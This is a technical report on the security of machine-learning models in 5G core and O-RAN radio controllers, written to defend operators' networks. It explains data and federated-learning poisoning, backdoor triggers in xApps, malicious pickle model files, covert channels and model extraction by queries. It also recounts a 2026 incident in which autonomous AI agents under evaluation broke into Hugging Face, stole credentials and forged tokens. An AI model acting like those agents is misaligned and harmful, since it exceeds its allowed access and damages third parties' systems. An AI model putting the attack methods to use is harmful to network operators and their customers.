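In federated learning, several sites train one model without pooling their raw data. A coordinator sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it on local records and returns only an update, the change in the parameters. The coordinator combines the updates, applies the result to the model and begins another round. *Hybrid Deep Learning-Federated Learning Powered Intrusion Detection System* (2025) describes NWDAFs that learn together this way without exposing raw data from connected devices.

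Federated learning keeps each site's records private, which makes poisoning harder to find because the coordinator cannot look at the records behind an update. An attacker who controls one site can poison its local data, or skip the training and send a made-up update.

Several experiments have poisoned the training data of systems that detect attacks. In *Entente* (2025), sites share an intrusion detector that learns from network logs which connections between computers are normal. A compromised site adds malicious connections to its own logs so that the shared model will treat them as normal. In one dataset split among four sites, 492 of the malicious connections ran between sites, which gave the attacker a reason to mislead the other sites' detectors as well.

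*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) reports a simpler attack on threat detection in connected vehicles. The attacker changed labels from malicious to benign, and the models' predictions moved further towards benign as the number of attacked vehicles and altered labels grew. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), the researchers altered 25 to 100 per cent of the labels at selected vehicles, which exchanged updates with their neighbours. The errors spread over several hops to vehicles that had not been attacked. The researchers first selected the vehicles whose own models were most accurate, which a real attacker might not be able to identify. They then selected vehicles by their connections, which an attacker could observe over the air.

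None of these experiments attacked an NWDAF, so how well such attacks would work in a 5G core is still uncertain.

The usual way to combine updates is to take the mean, which lets one attacker change the result greatly. Suppose five sites send updates for a single parameter: 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and a malicious 5.0. Their mean is 5.42 / 5 = 1.084, about ten times the mean of the four honest updates. The median is the middle value when the updates are sorted (0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 5.0), which is 0.11. It would still be 0.11 if the attacker sent 5,000. Methods such as the median, which limit the effect of a few extreme updates, are called robust aggregation.

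Several attackers can still move the median by sending moderate values. Suppose three malicious sites each send 0.13 and join the same four honest sites, whose own median is 0.105. The updates in order are then 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, and the median is 0.12. That is 14 per cent higher than the honest median, although no update looks extreme. As long as the attackers are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest updates. With five malicious sites against four honest ones, the median would be 0.13, and the attackers could set it to any value.

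A shift of 0.015 is small, but the attackers can push each of the model's many parameters in the direction that suits them and repeat this over many rounds of training. Honest sites will partly correct the error when they train on their own data, so the shifts don't fully add up.

Attackers can shift the median further when honest sites send different updates, as they do in a real network, where a city-centre cell and a rural one carry different traffic. If four honest sites send −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their median is 0.2. Three attackers who all send 0.6 raise it to 0.6, and their updates are identical to the one from the fourth honest site.

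Because of this variety, robust aggregation can also produce a shared model that works badly at a rural site with unusual but genuine conditions, since that site may have little influence on the median. The coordinator needs the individual updates to find their median, so the method also conflicts with a common privacy measure that uses encryption to reveal only their sum. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* describes an attacker who adapts with almost no additional computation, by adding a term to the site's training objective that shapes the malicious update.

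### Provenance records and plausibility filters

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, when it arrived, who or what has changed or labelled it, and which models were trained on it. Together with digital fingerprints of the files, it can reveal changes an intruder makes after the data is collected. If the operator later finds that a base station was compromised, this record shows which data to remove and which models to retrain.

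Provenance cannot show that a record was true when it arrived. The records from the infected phones that connect at three in the morning would have perfect provenance. But knowing the source lets an operator limit how much each source contributes. In the earlier example, eleven phones could supply 257 false records in a day. If the operator accepted no more than ten records a day from each device, the attacker would need 26 phones to supply the same number. The limit would make the attack harder but wouldn't prevent it, because an attacker with a large network of infected phones could still supply that many.

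Such a limit is easiest to include when the operator designs the data pipeline, because the source of old records can be hard to reconstruct. According to ETSI, the data that phones supply to the radio network's AI framework carries temporary identifiers. To count one phone's records over several weeks, the operator would have to keep the link between these identifiers and the subscriber, which takes storage and weakens the privacy that the identifiers provide.

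Plausibility filters check the values themselves. They can reject numbers outside a physical range, compare measurements that should agree, such as signal strength and error rate, or compare a cell with its neighbours. These checks require little computation and catch faulty equipment and careless attackers. Their main drawback is that they also discard genuine but unusual records, such as those from a storm or a crowded stadium, which the model needs to learn from.

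A patient attacker can stay just below the limit and let retraining raise it. Suppose the detector from the earlier example retrains every week on 1,000 new genuine records with an average of 50, and the attacker adds 200 false ones. In the first week, false records of 99 raise the average to about 58.2 and the alarm level to 116. In the second week, the attacker can add records of 116, which raise the average to 61 and the alarm level to 122. The attacker can now send 120 requests an hour without an alarm, which 200 false records in a single week would not have allowed. Comparing each new model with the original baseline, instead of last week's model, would expose this drift, but it would also raise alarms when customers' habits really change.

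Attackers can also generate false data that resembles real data. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. According to *PCDM* (2026), the output of these networks is so consistent that it can reveal the poisoning. The paper proposes diffusion models instead, which build each example from random noise and so produce more variety. Filtering out suspiciously similar records would be less useful against this more varied data.

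### Trusted data and what it can recover

An operator can keep a small set of data it has good reason to trust, such as data from a closed test cell with known phones. Using this data as a separate test set gives a fair measure of overall accuracy but is still likely to miss a backdoor.

Uddin and colleagues instead use trusted data to learn how measurements normally vary together. Their defence then corrects live inputs before they reach a suspect xApp. The operator doesn't have to retrain the xApp or inspect its internals.

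Suppose two rescaled measurements are always equal in normal operation, so all clean points lie on the line where they match. The true point is (3, 3), and the attacker adds a trigger of (1, −1), which gives (4, 2). The defence removes the trigger by replacing this point with the nearest one on the line, which is (3, 3). If the attacker adds (1, 1) instead, the result is (4, 4), which is already on the line, so the defence leaves it unchanged. With 160 numbers instead of two, the defence keeps the 20 directions in which the clean data varies most and removes everything outside them.

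In their main test, the researchers confined the triggers to the part that the defence removes. The defence then restored the normal score for all four attacks, in some settings after learning from as few as eight clean samples. A real attacker has no reason to keep to that restriction, and the researchers lifted it in a further test. They also tried an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct clean inputs and can follow both straight and curved patterns. In the table, 100 per cent recovery means that the model's score returned to what it was without an attack.

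| Attack | Part of the trigger outside normal patterns | Recovery with the straight-line method | Recovery with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

When the trigger resembles normal telemetry, the straight-line method detects it little better than guessing would. The autoencoder looks much stronger, but it needs its own training phase, and the researchers had not designed these triggers to evade it. A separate classifier distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly, but it had learned from examples of the same triggers, which an operator would not normally have.

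The trusted data must also be clean. When Uddin and colleagues contaminated 10 per cent of it, recovery from the unrestricted BadRL attack fell from 99.9 per cent to zero, because the defence had learned to treat the trigger as normal variation. Recovery from Q-Incept, however, rose from zero to 33 per cent. An operator that draws its "clean" sample from live telemetry therefore takes a considerable risk. Using a closed test cell avoids most of that risk, but someone has to run the cell and collect new samples as phones and traffic change.

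## Checking where a model comes from and delivering it intact

Operators train some models themselves, but they also buy models from suppliers or download them from public repositories such as Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). They usually cannot inspect the training data of these outside models and have only the finished file and the supplier's description of it.

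Suppose an operator obtains a fault detector this way. Staff download the file, load it on a test machine and measure its accuracy. They then enter it in a model registry, a store that tracks models and their versions, and package it for the network component that will run it. An attacker could alter or replace the file at any of these steps, and even loading it for the first test can be dangerous.

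### Why loading a model can run an attacker's code

A neural network's parameters are numbers arranged in arrays called tensors. Many developers save them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the loading program carries them out in order.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that one pickle instruction fetches a Python function by name and another calls it with values from the file. A harmless file might call a function that turns stored data back into a tensor. A malicious file can call `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes an attacker putting such a command at the front of a model file, so that opening the file deletes everything on the computer. A stealthier attacker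 could steal passwords and then let the model load normally, so that it passes every accuracy test.

SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this problem by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. An entry might list a tensor with 64 rows and 8 columns of four-byte numbers, stored in the first 2,048 bytes of data. The loading program copies those bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, and independent security audits support its reputation as safe. The operator still needs code that defines how the network's layers fit together, and that code can be malicious if it comes from the same download.

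An operator should not assume that a model format is safe just because it isn't pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* lists ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks, among those that can carry injected code. Kellas and colleagues agree that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations in specific settings, but report no known attacks.

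Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 45 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21 per cent offered nothing else. Users downloaded repositories containing pickle models 2.1 billion times a month. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered SafeTensors, so the figure doesn't show how many people loaded the riskier pickle file.

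People who must use pickle have two common defences. Scanners check for functions on a blocklist, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Restricted loaders allow only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's would have rejected at least one model in 15 per cent of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories the researchers examined, and some libraries switch it off to keep their models working.

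PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions the model needs, and permits only those. In its developers' test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded about 80 per cent of the 252 harmless ones. An attacker might still cause harm by combining permitted functions. An operator buying a model can avoid much of this risk by requiring SafeTensors in the contract, or by converting a pickle file to SafeTensors on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

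### Hashes and signatures

The operator needs a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the whole file, to check that the parameters are the ones the supplier released, because a safe format doesn't show this. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Changing one parameter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

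A hash on the download page offers little protection if an attacker can change both the page and the file. Ericsson therefore recommends encrypting the hash or sending it over a separate channel. A digital signature is another solution. The supplier has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to customers. Signing and verification work as follows:

1. The supplier computes the hash of the finished file.
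2. It uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash.
3. It sends the file and the signature to the operator, which already has the public key from a trusted source.
4. The operator computes the hash of the file it received.
5. Using the public key, the operator checks whether the signature matches this hash.
6. The operator's software loads the file only if the check succeeds.

Altering the file changes its hash, and an attacker without the private key cannot produce a signature that matches the new hash. The signature check must come before loading, because loading a malicious pickle file could run its code.

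The signature should also cover the files delivered with the model. Suppose the fault detector gives each record a score from 0 to 1, and a separate settings file sets the alarm threshold at 0.80. An attacker who changes the threshold to 0.99 can suppress most alarms without touching the model. To prevent this, the supplier can list the hash of every file in the package and sign the list.

As with the poisoned steering model, these measures don't protect the operator if the model was compromised before signing. Suppose a contractor at the supplier poisons the training data so that the detector ignores a failing power unit whenever its temperature readings follow a certain pattern. When the operator receives the model, the hash matches, the signature is valid and the SafeTensors file loads without running any code, but the detector still ignores the failing unit. If someone later discovers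 the backdoor, the operator can use the hash to find every site that runs the same file.

### An inventory of model components

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model and what it needs to run. It typically lists the model's version and hash, any earlier model the supplier fine-tuned to create it, the training and test datasets, and the exact versions of the software libraries. It can also name each part's supplier.

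An incident in March 2026 shows why the exact versions matter. LiteLLM is software that lets programs send requests to language models from different providers. Its *Security Update* (2026) reports that attackers compromised versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on the public Python package index, where they were available for about 40 minutes. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its automated build process.

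An operator with a current inventory could search it for those two version numbers instead of inspecting each system that might use the library. LiteLLM says customers who ran its official container image were unaffected, because the image pins its dependencies to specific versions instead of fetching the newest ones. However, pinning also stops security updates from arriving automatically.

The inventory is only as reliable as the information used to compile it. A supplier may not know what data went into a public model it fine-tuned, or may leave out details that no law or contract requires. The inventory would probably list the contractor's poisoned records as part of an ordinary dataset.

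### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed uploaded data. The agents gained control of that machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal computing clusters. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its models.

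Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. According to noze's summary of it, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and used two flaws in dataset processing. In one, a dataset's settings file listed files on Hugging Face's own machine as data, and the processing software read them, including passwords. The other let the attacker run Python code hidden in a settings template. A safe model file format would not have stopped either one, so an operator that downloads datasets should also process them on an isolated machine.

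Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The intruder had gained write access to source code, but noze reports that the company's review found no unauthorised changes and that its published software packages and container images matched their expected hashes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no altered package does not show that the intruder had no chance to alter one. The findings are also the company's own, and noze noted that they still lacked independent forensic confirmation.

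An operator that had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could download the same version again and compare the hashes to see whether the model had changed. This would work even if the intruder had tampered with Hugging Face's logs.

The intruder also stole a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, and used it to create valid tokens that gave access to internal systems. These tokens were unrelated to model files, but an attacker who stole a model-signing key could sign models in the same way, and customers would accept them until the supplier withdrew the key. A supplier can reduce this risk by keeping the key in separate hardware that signs files but never releases the key.

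### What repeating the tests can reveal

An operator should also test the model itself. The simplest test is to run it on a fixed set of inputs and compare the results with expected outputs provided by the supplier. If they differ by more than a rounding error, the operator may have the wrong version, a damaged file or incompatible software.

An operator can test a model on its own records to check whether the supplier's accuracy figure holds in its network. If the supplier claims 97 per cent and the operator measures 91 per cent on 10,000 records, the gap is too large to be chance, which would usually move the result by only about 0.3 percentage points. The cause could be tampering, or the model may have been trained on data from equipment that the operator doesn't use.

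A good test result is also easy to overinterpret. If the detector finds every fault in 3,000 randomly chosen fault records, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 such faults. This calculation assumes that future faults resemble the test records, but an attacker with a backdoor can choose an input that the tests left out.

Ericsson recommends regular simple checks for compromised models and advanced tests that try a wider range of attacks. Testers can add suspected triggers to the inputs, but they have to guess what the triggers are. Even a close guess may fail, as Souly and colleagues found with phrases similar to the trigger.

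ETSI warns that attackers can build poisoned models that write code for network design and appear to pass safety tests. The poisoned radio controllers that Uddin and colleagues tested also behaved normally without their triggers. ETSI adds that even unaltered public models can produce code with security weaknesses, so a failed test doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, though it is still a good reason not to use the model.

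### From the registry to the network

After testing, staff enter the model in the registry with its hash, signature, inventory and test results. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents a working NWDAF that uses MLflow, an open-source registry. An administrator registers a trained model. An analytics program in the NWDAF then requests a model for a particular task, such as detecting abnormal behaviour by phones. A provisioning service searches the registry and returns a web address through which the program can use the model. The service also notifies the program when a newer version appears in the registry.

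In the researchers' test, the model flagged phones whose behavior suggested they were part of a botnet, and the core's session function automatically disconnected them. Anyone who could register a new version of the model could therefore have disconnected innocent customers or kept infected phones connected, which makes permissions on the registry important.

The workflow that Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues describe has no signature check between registering a model and using it. They aimed to test automation and speed, and an operator could add a check. The check would have to be in the service that loads the model, because the analytics program only sends data to the web address and receives predictions. The service should also offer the newest approved version, not just the newest version.

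Before deployment, engineers often convert a model to suit the equipment that will run it. They may round its four-byte numbers to one byte each to save memory. Conversion produces a new file with a new hash, so the supplier's signature no longer matches. The operator has to verify the supplier's signature before the conversion, test the converted model and sign the result with its own key. Recording both hashes links the converted model to the original.

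Ericsson considers a product's authenticity check sufficient for a model built into it, but a model that arrives separately needs its own check. ETSI expects operators to run some models as compiled programs, either attached to network functions or as standalone functions. These programs contain executable code, so the operator loses the main safety advantage of a format that stores only numbers.

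The receiving component should also refuse old models, because an attacker could send a correctly signed version with a known weakness. Ericsson recommends version control to prevent this. One way is to include a version number in the signed data and accept only numbers higher than the current model's. An operator that discovers a poisoned model can still return to an earlier one by signing it again with a higher number.

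### Three routes to a customer's phone

Some models run on customers' phones, for example to improve handovers between cells. ETSI describes three possible routes for delivering these models. In all three, the model comes from an application function, which may be outside the operator's core network. One route uses the mobile network's control plane, which carries signalling such as registration messages. Another uses its user plane, which carries customers' data, and a hybrid route combines the two.

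| Step | Control plane | User plane | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a key | The core derives it from the security already in place for the phone's signalling | The application requests a key tied to conditions for using the model | The application requests a key that comes from a control-plane method |
| Protecting the model | The core encrypts it and protects it against changes and replay | The application does this with the key it received | The application does this with the key it received |
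| Sending the model | Through signalling | As ordinary data | Normally as ordinary data |
| Receiving the model | The phone verifies it and uses it under the set conditions | The same | The same |
| Reporting success | The application receives confirmation over its secure link to the core | No separate report | A report follows successful use |

The control-plane route gives the operator the most control. The application sends the model to the core over an existing secure link, and the core protects it from there to the phone. The operator could therefore inspect or refuse a model before any phone receives it.

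A large model sent in signalling messages competes for capacity with the signalling that keeps phones connected. Suppose each message could carry 8,000 bytes of a model. A model with 10,000 four-byte parameters would need five messages per phone, but one with five million parameters would need 2,500. Sending the larger model to 10,000 phones would take 25 million messages, not counting repeats. An operator could spread the transfer over several days, but that would also delay an urgent repair to a faulty model.

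The user plane already carries video and other large files, so it can handle large models. The application can protect the model all the way to the phone, and the operator can easily outsource the work. But then the operator cannot see or control what the phone receives. ETSI gives the example of an outside organisation that sends phones a model for improving handovers. If the model makes handovers slow or unreliable, customers will blame the operator.

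The hybrid route uses signalling only to arrange the keys and sends the model as data. For the keys, ETSI names two existing methods, GBA and AKMA, which let an application and a phone establish a shared key based on the customer's mobile subscription. The model's owner shares control over the distribution with the customer's home operator and the operator whose network the phone is using. This suits roaming customers and models that belong to another company, two cases that ETSI says the user-plane route doesn't fully support.

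The hybrid route looks best for large models, but it requires these organisations to agree on who can issue or withdraw a key. ETSI gives no measurements of signalling load, so an operator would have to test how large a model the control plane can carry. Whichever route it chooses, the transport key shows only that the model arrived intact from whoever encrypted it. To check who made the model, the phone would also need the supplier's signature.

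## Controlling who can reach the data, the models and their outputs

A model delivered intact can still be copied, replaced or fed misleading inputs if too many people and programs can reach it. Operators limit access with authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether to allow it.

A single permission for "the AI system" is too broad because it covers at least six kinds of access, each of which allows a different attack. Reading telemetry can reveal where customers go. Writing telemetry can mislead the live model and poison the training data for the next one. Someone who can start training can do so just after false records arrive. An attacker who can replace a model has no need for most other attacks. Querying a model can be enough to copy it, and downloading its parameters gives the attacker an exact copy and the knowledge needed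 for white-box attacks.

### Permissions in one traffic-steering system

*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes a traffic-steering system with one rApp and five xApps. The rApp gathers long-term data, trains a model and sends steering policies to the near-real-time controller. On that controller, a monitoring xApp collects measurements from the base stations and stores them in the shared database. A prediction xApp uses them to estimate the throughput each phone would get in its own cell and in neighbouring ones, while an anomaly xApp looks for phones that behave strangely. The steering xApp combines all this to choose a cell, and a control xApp sends the instruction to the base station.

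The table shows one way to divide the six permissions among these applications under least privilege, with two staff roles added.

| Role | Read telemetry | Write telemetry | Start training | Replace a model | Query a model | Download parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering rApp | Historical data | No | Yes, on approved data | No | Its own | Its own |
| Monitoring xApp | From base stations | Yes | No | No | No | No |
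| Prediction xApp | Yes | No | No | No | Its own | Its own, at start-up |
| Anomaly xApp | Phone data only | No | No | No | Its own | Its own, at start-up |
| Steering xApp | Yes | No | No | No | Its own and the prediction model | Its own, at start-up |
| Control xApp | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data scientist | Historical data without identities | No | In the test environment | No | In the test environment | Test copies |
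| Release engineer | No | No | No | Yes, with a colleague's approval | Fixed test inputs | No |

Only the monitoring xApp can write measurements. The prediction and anomaly xApps also produce data that others use, so each needs its own storage area, which the steering xApp can read but not change. No role can both start training and replace the live model, so an attacker with one stolen account could not both train a poisoned model and deploy it. But an urgent replacement at night then needs two people.

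The control xApp has none of the six permissions, yet it can move phones between cells. Operators therefore have to separately control the right to send commands.

### Tokens for analytics data in the 5G core

The core's functions normally communicate over mutually authenticated TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. For authorisation, 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026) relies on access tokens, which are signed statements of who may use which service. The Network Repository Function (NRF), which keeps a profile of every function in the core, issues these tokens.

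Requests for data often pass through the coordinating function that prevents duplicate collection. Without further checks, that function could fetch data for an NWDAF with no right to it. 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System*, the Release 18 edition of the same specification, sets out the following steps:

1. The NWDAF obtains a token from the NRF for the coordinating function.
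2. It sends its request with this token and a signed statement of its own identity.
3. The coordinating function checks the token, finds the function that holds the data and asks the NRF for a second token, passing on the signed statement.
4. The NRF checks that both the NWDAF and the coordinating function may use that source, and issues a token that names both.
5. The source authenticates the NWDAF and checks the token before supplying the data.
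6. The coordinating function forwards the data to the NWDAF.

If another NWDAF later requests data that the coordinating function is already collecting, the source still has to verify the new requester's token, so sharing one collection among several users doesn't bypass the permissions.

Protection is weaker in a network with older equipment. According to the 2026 edition, a data source built to Release 16 authenticates and authorises only the coordinating function. If an attacker took over that function, the data source could not determine on whose behalf the function was requesting data.

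The NWDAF that faces other operators holds a list of the analytics each roaming partner may request, and it determines how far to anonymise or restrict the answer. 3GPP leaves the methods to implementers, so two operators can both follow the specification and still reveal quite different amounts about the same customers. Outside applications connect through an exposure function, which must hide the identifiers of the core's internal functions from them and can replace subscribers' internal identifiers with external ones.

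In federated learning, the NRF checks the supplier of the coordinating NWDAF against a list that each participant has registered. Once the coordinator has selected a participant, that participant needs no separate authorisation to receive the shared model, so every participant ends up with a copy of the parameters. The tokens also do not guarantee the quality of a participant's updates, so an authorised site can still send poisoned ones.

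### Passing models from training to inference

At first, 3GPP's *Nnwdaf_MLModelProvision Service* limited the transfer of NWDAF models to equipment from a single vendor. The 2026 edition of TS 33.501 has a procedure for sharing models between vendors, based on lists of permitted suppliers.

When a training function registers with the NRF, it lists the suppliers whose products may receive its models for each type of analytics. When an inference function requests a token, the NRF checks that the function's supplier is on that list. The training function then verifies the token and adds the requester to a separate list for that model. If the model is in a separate repository, the inference function needs a second token, and the repository checks the model's list before it gives out the file's address. If the model has no list, only the training function that stored it can retrieve it.

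The procedure also limits onward sharing. Suppose supplier A lets suppliers B and C receive a model, and B's training function shares its models with C and D. The NRF refuses B's training function a token for A's model, because otherwise B could pass the model to D without A's consent.

All this depends on the NRF, because a training function cannot verify a requester's supplier itself. An intruder who could edit the NRF's records might register a function under a permitted supplier's name and receive a valid token. The records therefore need at least as much protection as the models.

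The repository has to store models encrypted unless it and the training function belong to the same system, vendor and security domain. But 3GPP leaves the encryption method to the vendors and doesn't specify how the key reaches the recipient, so two compliant products may be unable to exchange a model until their vendors agree on a method. The easiest agreement is probably to use one long-lived key for every model and every site, but anyone who stole that key could read all the models.

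3GPP has extended the procedure to the core's location function, which can use a model to calculate a phone's position. In late 2025, 3GPP was still studying access to models for application-layer AI services. Its draft *TR 33.786* (2025) listed this access as a key issue.

### xApps, rApps and the controllers' interfaces

The O-RAN Alliance, an association of operators, suppliers and research bodies, writes the specifications for the radio controllers, and its Working Group 11 handles security. Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid summarise the group's study of the near-real-time controller in *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC*. The study identified 14 potential risks. It recommends sorting xApps into security zones by the threat they pose, and requiring authentication and authorisation for any communication between zones.

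Operators asked suppliers for similar controls. Deutsche Telekom's (2023) Open RAN priorities require certificate-based authentication on the near-real-time controller's programming interfaces, over either mutual TLS or IPsec, a protocol that encrypts network traffic packet by packet. They also require OAuth 2.0, the token system that the 5G core uses, for authorisation. For the slower controller, O-RAN Software Community's *Security Architecture Prototyping* describes an open-source prototype that applies mutual TLS and OAuth 2.0 to rApps and adds a login system for users.

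Authorisation for the E2 link to the base stations took longer, and the O-RAN Alliance was still developing it when version 4.0 of the security requirements was current. Encryption and authentication let a base station confirm that an instruction came from the genuine controller, but a hostile xApp on that controller would use the same link. Later additions to the requirements include validation of the data that the controller receives over E2 (O-RAN Alliance, 2025). Like the plausibility filters on training data, this check lets believable false values through.

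Encrypting the E2 link adds little delay. Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, added IPsec to the link and found at most 50 microseconds of extra processing delay, half a per cent of the controller's shortest control period of 10 milliseconds. Each packet grew by at least 57 bytes. The link's capacity was 1,370 megabits per second with AES-GCM and about 510 with AES-CBC. With ten phones connected, it carried an average of only 3.5 megabits per second, so either algorithm would have been enough in that test. Processor time was the main constraint. It rose with traffic, so a busy base station may need faster processors or dedicated encryption hardware.

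Software has lagged behind these specifications. Dayaratne and colleagues cite research that found the component managing E2 connections used plain HTTP, so an attacker with access to that traffic could read and alter it. They also warn that a hostile xApp could send out false routing tables to divert messages between other xApps. Balint and colleagues tried to build on a known routing weakness and concluded that they could not divert messages this way without disrupting service, which would hinder an attacker trying to stay hidden but not one seeking an outage.

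Balint and colleagues then found two other ways for xApps in separate zones to exchange data in the open-source controller's J release. Both went through the component that handles subscriptions to base-station data, which still accepted requests over unsecured HTTP. The slower one carried about 17.5 bytes per second. At that rate, a model with 21 four-byte parameters would leak in five seconds and one with five million in about 13 days. The faster one reliably carried about 35 kilobytes per second, enough to leak the larger model in under ten minutes. However, it needed access to a debugging function that a well-isolated system would probably block. Client authentication, which Working Group 11 had already proposed, would close the slower route. The researchers tested the controller on a laptop, so commercial products may behave differently.

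### One xApp writing what another reads

A simpler attack is to change records in the shared database. Suppose the monitoring xApp records that a cell is using 30 per cent of its capacity, and a hostile xApp changes the figure to 95 per cent before the prediction xApp reads it. The prediction xApp then expects poor throughput in that cell, and the steering xApp sends phones elsewhere. Checking the model's hash and signature would not detect the attack, because the model is unchanged. Encrypting E2 would not prevent it either, because the base station sent an accurate report and the attacker changed the data after it arrived.

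Dayaratne and colleagues assume that a hostile xApp can read and write to this database, partly because, they report, Working Group 11's study noted a lack of authentication or authorisation for the controller's databases. A database needs authentication to tell one xApp from another, and authorisation to restrict which of them can change its data. A single password shared by all xApps would keep out strangers but would not stop the attack in this example, because the hostile xApp would have the password too.

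A better design gives each xApp its own identity and sets separate rules for each type of record. The traffic-steering system keeps phone measurements and cell measurements in separate areas of the database, so the rules could let the monitoring xApp write to both and the prediction xApp only read them. The monitoring xApp could also sign each record, including a time and a sequence number so that nobody can reuse an old one. Any xApp reading the records would then detect a change even if the database's rules failed. With 100 phones each sending four reports a second, this would require 400 signatures a second, and each xApp would have to verify the records it reads.

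The O-RAN Alliance later reported that Working Group 11 had turned its findings into requirements for the controller's internal programming interfaces, external interfaces, xApps and platform, and had written test cases for them. Its general requirements also include least-privilege access control and logging. Installed controllers may not meet these requirements.

In the J release, the shared database runs on Redis, a widely used open-source data store. Balint and colleagues used network policies to stop their two xApps from communicating through shared storage. Such a policy allows or blocks a whole connection, so it can't let an xApp read cell measurements while preventing it from changing them. An xApp that needs to read the database therefore also needs rules inside the database. Redis can restrict each user to certain commands and records, but only if someone configures it to. An operator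 can check these restrictions on a test controller by logging in with the prediction xApp's credentials and trying to overwrite a measurement.

Even with correct access rules, an intruder could take over the monitoring xApp. The rules would not block the false values it then wrote, because it is the one application allowed to write.

### Recovering a model from its answers

Some attacks use only permissions that the operator intended to grant. Suppose the prediction xApp uses a linear model with 20 input measurements:

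y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Here y is the predicted throughput, the x values are the measurements, each w is the weight of one measurement, and b is a constant. An attacker who can choose the inputs and see exact outputs has 21 unknowns to find.

The attacker first sets every measurement to zero. If the answer is 12.0, then b is 12.0. Next, the attacker sets the first measurement to 1 and leaves the others at zero. If the answer is 14.5, then w₁ is 2.5. Repeating this for the other 19 measurements reveals the whole model after 21 queries.

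In a real network, an attacker can rarely set every input to zero, but other values work too. Each query gives one equation, and 21 equations determine 21 unknowns as long as none of them follows from the rest. That condition fails when some measurements always move together. If used and free capacity always add up to 100 per cent, for example, the attacker can't separate their two weights from the constant. A copy with the wrong split still gives the right answer for every input that can occur.

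A rate limit only delays this attack, which takes 21 minutes at one query a minute and three weeks at one a day. The steering xApp may need many predictions every second, so a limit strict enough to hinder the attacker would make the model useless.

Rounding the outputs gives limited protection because an attacker can make larger changes to the inputs. If the model rounds to the nearest 0.1, a weight calculated from two answers can be wrong by up to 0.1 when the attacker changes a measurement by one unit, but only by up to 0.001 when the change is 100 units. Converting the result into a probability p is no safer if the model reports p exactly, because the attacker can recover the linear value by calculating ln(p/(1 − p)).

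An attacker needs more queries if the model returns only a label, such as "move" or "stay". The label changes at a boundary, and the attacker can find a point on it by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If a load of 0 gives "stay" and 100 gives "move", the attacker tries 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and so on. Ten queries locate the change to within about 0.1. For a linear model with 20 measurements, 20 suitable boundary points determine the whole boundary. A good approximation therefore takes about 200 queries, plus a few to find starting points on each side. Halving the error takes one more query per point. The attacker doesn't learn the scale of the weights but can predict every decision without it.

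Larger models are harder to recover exactly. A neural network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 5,569 parameters, and its equations are nonlinear. Different sets of parameters can also produce identical outputs. But an attacker seldom needs the original parameters. The attacker can collect the model's inputs and outputs and train a substitute on them that agrees with the original most of the time. The number of queries needed depends on the model and on the accuracy the attacker wants.

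An attacker can get this material from a radio controller without sending any queries. Dayaratne and colleagues describe a hostile xApp that reads leftover training data, live inputs and the model's outputs from the shared database. If the prediction xApp handles 100 phones once a second, an hour of reading yields 360,000 examples. The attacker sends no unusual inputs and reaches no query limit. Permission to read a model's inputs and outputs together is therefore nearly as sensitive as permission to query it. Dayaratne and colleagues did not measure how accurate the copied model would be.

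### What a model's answers reveal about customers

Membership inference against a traffic-steering model could show that the training set contains a certain phone's records from a certain cell, and so where the phone's owner had been. Models tend to make smaller errors on their training records than on new ones, so a common method is to check whether the model's prediction for a known record is unusually accurate. If it is, the record is more likely to have been in the training set.

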